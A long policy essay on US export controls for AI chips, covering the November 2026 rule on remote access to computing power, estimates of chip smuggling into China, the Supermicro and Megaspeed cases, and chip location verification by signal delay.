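Whether it does depends partly on how the exporter classifies the item. AI chips for data centres fall under entry 3A090 of the American control list, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A data-centre chip is in the most tightly controlled part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, but each operation counts double, so the TPP is the same.

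The original controls of October 2022 also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed in two models, the A800 and H800, and went on selling them in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the speed criterion and added a test of performance relative to the chip's area. The area test makes it harder to build a large system from many small chips that each stay below the main limit.

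The exporter must then check which BIS country group the destination is in. The important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules add Macau, and they treat Hong Kong as part of China.

Even a sale to a friendly country can need a licence because of the end user or the end use. The buyer may be on the Entity List, have a Chinese parent company, or plan to use the chip for something that BIS restricts everywhere, such as work on nuclear weapons. Restrictions on end use generally apply only when the exporter has "knowledge" of the use. In export law, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs (BIS calls them "red flags").

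BIS can also tell a single company by letter that a particular sale needs a licence. It did so in April 2025 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the published limits.

A licence application names the buyer, any intermediaries and the final user, and describes the goods and their purpose. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can review it. Depending on the type of sale, the regulations start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case decision. A licence can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report deliveries, and the exporter must keep its records for five years. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, far more than the penalties for ignoring a survey under the Defense Production Act.

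### Renting what they could not buy

BIS long held that selling computing time was not an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no controlled hardware, software or technology, only the results of a calculation.

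The October 2023 rule dealt with a related problem, Chinese companies buying chips for their foreign branches. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips outside China "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in a D:5 country or Macau. The example BIS gave in the provision was a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, which would own or at least control the chips. BIS did not mention there a Malaysian company that bought chips for its own data centre and rented them to Chinese customers.

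Many companies thought this arrangement was legal. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that companies in Southeast Asia could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese firms. As chip sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the world's top ten importers of AI chips, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), which suggests that some of those chips were also smuggled on to China.

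In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had already proposed closing the gap through cloud providers, using checks like those banks make on their clients. A provider would establish the identity of any customer that used more than a set amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They argued that this would be more precise than a ban on chip sales. A cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend the account at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip after delivery.

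*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, developed the idea by describing four roles cloud providers could play: securing the models and equipment they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against customers who break them. Providers already hold much of the necessary information because they bill customers for the chips and hours they use. Billing data can reveal a large training run without anyone reading the customer's data or code, but they reveal much less about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

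The Commerce Department proposed a version of this scheme on 29 January 2024. American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks, and Commerce could restrict access for particular customers or countries. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions in services as well as goods. A year later, *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) still described the requirements as a draft.

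Even if Commerce had adopted it, the proposal would have left much of the gap open. It applied to American cloud companies and their resellers, so a Malaysian company renting out its own chips would have had no duty to identify anyone.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. Eighteen close allies could import them with few restrictions, while D:5 countries and Macau stayed largely cut off. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government.

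A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could apply for a general authorisation instead of a licence for each shipment.

The rule also put an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which would have affected some remote training. If a Chinese company trained such a model in a foreign data centre, sending the weights to China would have required a licence, even though the chips stayed where they were.

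Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It left the older controls on China in place and issued a policy statement on cloud providers that train AI models for companies from China and other embargoed countries. As Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains, supplying chips to such a provider raised a red flag because the model might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter had to look into that possibility, but the statement did not prohibit all remote training for Chinese companies.

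For the next eighteen months, BIS left the worldwide rule in place but neither enforced nor replaced it. In May 2026 guidance, BIS reminded exporters that the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied in every country.

### Licences for the H200

In December 2025, while Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, the Trump administration agreed to let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200. BIS (2026) implemented the decision in a January rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

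To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and read its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the limit, at about 36,000. The memory limit matters because a chip generating text must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H200 has larger and faster memory than the H100, an advantage that TPP does not measure.

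The rule also says that the total TPP of a product that a company ships to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and exporters must check their Chinese customers. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must list any remote users from China and seven other places who will rent the chips. The H200 licences therefore covered remote use before the November rule did.

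The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States. To qualify, Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips must first enter the country, where they face a 25 per cent import tariff that President Trump announced in the same week. The government therefore collects revenue from sales it could have forbidden.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, which makes it harder for Chinese chipmakers to win customers. Opponents reply that the sales give Chinese developers the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them.

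By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved licences for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had shipped. A licence only permits a sale, and the buyer, the buyer's government or the tariff can still prevent it. The number of chips approved is therefore a poor measure of how much compute China gained.

Some members of Congress want a say in these decisions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would treat sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like foreign arms sales. The administration would have to notify two congressional committees, and Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. The power to block licences would probably be weak, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress has never stopped an arms sale that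 way. The notifications could matter more, since BIS does not normally publish individual licences.

### The rule on remote access

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country quotas and the control on model weights.

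Its central provision, section 744.24, covers advanced chips, servers and related software supplied to data centres in any foreign country. Suppliers need a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

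Data centres count together towards the limit if they are "linked", meaning that a network lets them share work and operate as a single resource. Operators therefore can't avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from those that serve everyone else.

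A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble extends the provision to a customer that trains AI models for a D:5 company or provides models to one. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owner could therefore bring its data centre over the limit if it rents 800 H100s to train a model for a client in Beijing.

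The supplier must find this out by obtaining records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether Chinese or other D:5 persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know that the sale needs a licence, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Without this presumption, it would normally be hard to accuse a supplier of knowledge when it knows little about its customer's customers.

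A supplier that ships chips without a licence must also give the recipient a notice. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the supplier must use it to tell the recipient that serving D:5 companies above the limit would require a licence, and that whoever uses the chips this way must apply for it. The duty to apply therefore falls on the data centre, even if another company imported the chips.

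A data centre operator can need a licence when the use of its chips changes, even if no chip moves. Suppose an operator in Thailand installs 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later leases half of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, and the operator needs a licence before that use begins.

Data centres that were already serving D:5 companies above the limit on 19 November must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Chips already on their way to a customer that day had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

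BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social media. The data centre must use the computing power exclusively for this purpose, and BIS must receive a report. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The same chips could switch between ranking videos and training a language model, so the exception depends on whether the operator can distinguish the two uses and reports honestly.

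A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports must identify the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

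An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips under this exclusion. Like any local operator, however, it still needs a licence under section 744.24 to rent out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

The rule also closes off a third source, chips designed in China and made in foreign factories. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are intended for data centres, and the rule removes several ways of showing otherwise. They now generally need a licence to supply such chips to a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The rule affects some friendly countries too. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

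### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

A data centre exceeds the limit when it gives D:5 companies access to 758 H100s, since twelve million divided by 15,832 is just under 758. These chips would fill 95 of the eight-chip servers described earlier, which together draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. With newer equipment, the limit is five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system or four of its GB300 system.

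Dividing the limit by 16, the bit length most often used to describe training speed, gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Over 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At that rate, a cluster at the limit would need the following times to complete some of the training runs discussed in the previous section:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
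|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 8 months |
| EU notification threshold | 10²⁵ | About 13 months |
| US and state thresholds | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |

The estimate for V3 is reasonable. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which computes as fast as the H100, and 758 such chips would take about five months to provide that many hours.

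The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model, and less than a hundredth of the computing power of the clusters covered by Biden's reporting duty. It will cover large Chinese laboratories as well as firms that adapt existing models or run a popular chatbot, because the rule does not distinguish training from everyday use. Several small customers can together push a data centre over the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and predicts that it will affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's small-order limit would have.

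The rule misses some large users because TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer rents them. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for a year could perform about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations without taking the data centre over the limit, while one that rented 5,000 for a day would exceed the limit with about a fiftieth as much work. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and train a separate model at each.

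There is a second test, based on the 2023 rule about chips supplied "for an entity" from China. BIS now says that this rule applies when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's total compute remotely. The two tests can give different answers for the same business:

| Data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Share of compute | Aggregate TPP | Test exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
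| 10,000 H100s | 3,000, by several companies | 30% | 47.5 million | 12 million limit |
| 500 H100s | 400, by one company | 80% | 6.3 million | 50 per cent test |
| 10,000 H100s | 700, by one company | 7% | 11.1 million | Neither |

In November Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator that followed this advice could pass the second test and still far exceed the new limit.

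The rule does not cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them. Under this rule, a Chinese company that is not otherwise under sanctions could still rent chips in Virginia. The 2024 customer-identification proposal targeted that kind of service, so the two measures would have complemented each other.

### Does the law let BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act authorises BIS to control exports of items, as well as certain activities by Americans, but it doesn't mention renting computing power. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for the whole rule, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to change the statute, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS control remote access to items directly. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become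 law. Critics can ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had this power.

BIS can answer that the rule controls only chips, though it takes into account what buyers will do with them. In the rule, BIS calls it a "logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Export law has long let BIS consider how a buyer will use a product. For example, BIS can refuse to let a company sell a machine tool to a missile factory, although making missiles abroad is not itself an American export.

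That answer is strong for chips that have not yet shipped, but weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns and wants to use differently. For the latter, BIS relies on the definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change of end use. A court would have to accept that renting the same chips to a different customer is such a change, despite the advisory opinions that treated computing time as a service outside the regulations.

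The 90-day requirement for existing services has the weakest basis. The data centre has imported nothing new and has not changed how it uses its chips. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the data centre would violate without a licence. The rule says only that the data centre may "face future export restrictions". This may be enough to make a company comply if it needs new Nvidia chips every year, since BIS clearly can refuse future shipments.

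The rule is also harder to challenge in court because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company could still argue that BIS exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, or it could wait for a penalty and contest that. Few chip suppliers are likely to take the risk while they depend on BIS for licences.

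### Was remote access already illegal?

BIS claims that its 50 per cent test is not new. According to the rule's preamble, the 2023 provision "has never been limited" to cases in which a Chinese company receives the chips. On this view, it has always covered chips that a Chinese company paid for indirectly or mainly used remotely. BIS advises companies that violated the provision to report themselves. The usual time limit for penalties is five years, so BIS could still pursue every such deal since November 2023.

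The wording partly supports BIS. A seller can supply a chip "for" a company without sending it "to" them, and a data centre built to serve one Chinese customer fits the phrase quite naturally. But the example in the text was a Chinese cloud provider, the older opinions held that computing time was not an export, and the May 2025 statement treated remote training as a warning sign rather than a violation in itself. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review expects them to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

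American courts generally do not let an agency punish conduct without fair warning that it was illegal. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule, partly because that reading would have imposed large liabilities on an industry for its past conduct. BIS would therefore have a better case against a data centre that it had warned individually, or one that a Chinese company had secretly financed, than against an operator that openly rented out chips and relied on published advice.

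### The burden on data centres

A foreign operator must now investigate who owns its customers and share the results with its chip supplier, which may also sell to the operator's competitors. Ownership can be hard to establish when a company has many investors or has recently moved its headquarters. BIS requires these checks because it expects Chinese companies to reorganise to escape the rule, but the checks apply equally to an operator whose customers have no connection to China. That operator must prove there is no connection, and it can lose its next delivery if a customer refuses to answer.

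Egan and Heim's comparison with banks is a partial reply. Banks routinely identify the owners of corporate clients, and a cloud provider that leases hundreds of expensive chips to one customer normally already knows something about that customer. However, Egan and Heim's proposal relied on cooperation between governments and a threshold high enough to leave ordinary users alone. The November rule has a low threshold, and the US government imposed it on foreign companies without their governments' agreement. BIS has also reserved the right to use import restrictions and Entity List designations in response to countries that tolerate evasion.

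### A divided administration

When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS must still interpret the rule, decide applications and investigate violations.

The administration's licensing policy has the same tension. If the nearly 880,000 chips approved by May were all as powerful as the H200, they would amount to about 1,160 times the November rule's limit for a data centre abroad. The January rule also kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

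One argument for this order of preference is that sales to China earn revenue for the government and are limited to older chips, whereas foreign data centres can offer Chinese customers Nvidia's newest models. But American inspectors cannot reach a chip in China, while a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer if BIS demands it. Officials who care most about control would favour renting over selling, as Egan and Heim did.

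Case-by-case review leaves this disagreement unresolved. BIS could use the rule to gather information by licensing most existing services on condition that operators report their Chinese customers, or it could refuse the licences and stop much of the trade. Operators that want to keep their Chinese customers need a decision by 17 February 2027.

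## Finding out where chips have gone

BIS can enforce the conditions of an export licence only if it can find the chips, and Nvidia often does not know where its chips are. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had moved some of them into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

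### How a diverted chip travels

Nvidia sells AI chips mainly to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers and sell those to AI developers and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors. A smuggler needs a buyer in this chain who looks like a genuine customer outside China.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a case uncovered by the news site The Information. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia inspected them. Nvidia insisted on an inspection because the order was so large, according to Epoch AI's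 *Diversion and resale* (2026). Some weeks later, the chips left for China.

Setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while investigators can take years to expose one. The profits are large. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* puts the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so the legal risk falls mostly on people outside China.

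### What records, inspections and informants reveal

Sales records name the company that bought a server, but that company may be a shell. Grunewald and Fist argue that American law gives exporters little reason to look further, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine companies that did not know about a violation. They want BIS to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors, approve shipping companies in advance and require digital waybills. These measures would make shipping documents harder to falsify, but they would not make it harder to move servers again after they reach their declared destination.

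Customs records can reveal a flow of goods that individual sellers hide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Smugglers may have hidden the goods from Malaysian customs and declared them in China, where they had less to fear. But trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and they do not show which chips are inside a server.

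BIS can also carry out end-use checks, in which officers visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there and what the buyer uses them for. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, less than Grunewald and Fist's estimate of smugglers' profits from three reported cases. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also restrict BIS's investigations inside China.

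Smugglers can fool inspectors who check only the labels on servers. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. To detect this, an inspector would have to switch on the machine and read the identity stored in the chip.

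Nvidia's own inspectors can compare what they find with the company's sales records. But they have no legal power to enter a building, and Nvidia earns money from the customers they inspect. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in December, Representative Brian Mast said the company had probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports. Nvidia still has some interest in strict checks, because widespread smuggling could lead BIS to ban sales to more countries.

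A smuggler's employees and business partners may know what the paperwork conceals. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, so it would need more staff if the rewards brought in more reports.

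Intelligence agencies can learn of a scheme from intercepted messages before the chips leave a warehouse. Prosecutors may be unable to use this evidence in open court without revealing how the agencies obtained it, but BIS can use it to decide which buyer to visit. Grunewald and Fist recommend that the government make export enforcement a top intelligence priority and set up a joint team of analysts.

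### How many chips reached China

In an October 2023 paper, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, into China that year. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 had arrived in 2024, though they thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two smuggling routes using factors such as the number of vendors and how many chips each sold in a year. Their figures came mostly from journalists' interviews with people in the trade.

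They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering servers had an average of about 1,200 chips, and those offering separate cards had about 400. Some of the listings were probably fake, and large buyers are unlikely to shop there, so the search is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

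Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026. It converts each chip into the number of H100s with the same speed on 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as more than two. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this by combining two calculations:

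- **Diversion:** The researchers added up chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. They reduced the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have arrived, then increased it for smuggling that nobody detected. The result was about 530,000.
- **Resale:** They multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result was about 700,000.

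The table compares these figures with those from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, which based its estimate for 2025 on CNAS's. Ranges are in brackets.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
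| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale calculation. The diversion calculation depends on the share of chip smuggling that investigators have found, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25. That range implies a true total between 1.25 and 10 times the known one. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

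Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 per cent of the known total, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch AI wrote. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing. There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the number of chips could easily be half or twice the median estimate. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### Two prosecutions

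In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, over servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold the servers to a front company in order to send most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

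BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public. According to prosecutors, the company could not store or use as many servers as it was buying. A supplier could check for this by comparing an order with the buyer's floor space and electricity supply.

In a smaller case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner have already pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the results of the investigation, which it called Operation Gatekeeper, in December 2025. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) puts the value at $160 million or more. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that probably reached China.

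The network used buyers and warehouses inside the United States, where a sale between American companies does not need an export licence. Prosecutors say its members then relabelled the chips with an invented brand and declared them as generic computer parts. One defendant allegedly helped stage sham inspections to mislead American officials. By mid-November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

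### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the main public reason to suspect smuggling, but it does not prove it, because some chips could have been in storage or gone to lawful buyers.

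The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department in mid-November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that in June BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. Huang later told senators that it did so after some inspections had been blocked.

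The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation in late 2025, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Times said the transfer followed contact between Nvidia's lawyers and the Commerce agents, while a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The agencies' joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. BIS found a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing products, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. That finding does not establish that they smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

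Other claims about Megaspeed remain unproven. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the company's chips had turned up in Shanghai. Huang said in December that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. He had earlier said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, which is hard to reconcile with the blocked inspections. US officials also suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a report that officials disagreed about the evidence and that the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion.

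The case shows that BIS could spot a suspicious buyer but took about two years to restrict it publicly. Nvidia's no-sell list was private, so other sellers had no official notice to avoid Megaspeed. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan account critical of Commerce, cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it. Megaspeed knew about the investigation by June 2025, when agents visited its offices, so the need to avoid alerting a suspect, which sometimes leads investigators to delay public action, would not explain the delay after that. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both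 criticised the delay.

McGuire also doubts that the listing does much, because Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation. That designation extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission would mainly affect weaker chips. On this reading, the listing still matters because BIS will refuse Megaspeed licences by default.

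### Measuring a chip's distance by signal delay

Inspectors could check far more chips if each chip could prove its location over a network. The usual proposal has a trusted server send the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Since the signal travels both ways:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

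Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. If it takes one millisecond, the limit is 100 kilometres.

The chip may be much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. An owner can also slow the reply on purpose, and passing the message through another computer adds delay. All of these make the chip look farther away than it is, but nobody can make it look nearer, because the chip cannot answer before the number arrives and the signal cannot exceed its maximum speed.

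Suppose BIS has approved a data centre near Singapore and uses a server in the city to time replies from chips. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a building next door to the server with a slow connection. The method can confirm that a chip is near an approved site, but it cannot prove that a chip has been diverted.

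Several servers in different places can narrow the area if the replies are fast enough. The limit has to be tighter near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a limit of 1,000 kilometres around it would include a large part of southern China. Some microwave and satellite links carry signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, which raises the strict limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres.

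The result is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap device at the approved site, and that device would answer quickly while the chip worked in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so a regulator would have to require regular proof of location and investigate chips that stopped providing it. Some would be broken or in storage, but inspectors would know which chips to check. Grunewald and Fist suggest making such proof a condition of export licences. Proof of location would not show who was using the chip, so enforcing the rule on remote access would still require a separate check on customers.

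### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

By December 2025, Nvidia had developed a way to check where its chips are. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) describes it as optional software that uses the chip's security functions and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and was looking into support for older models, including the H100.

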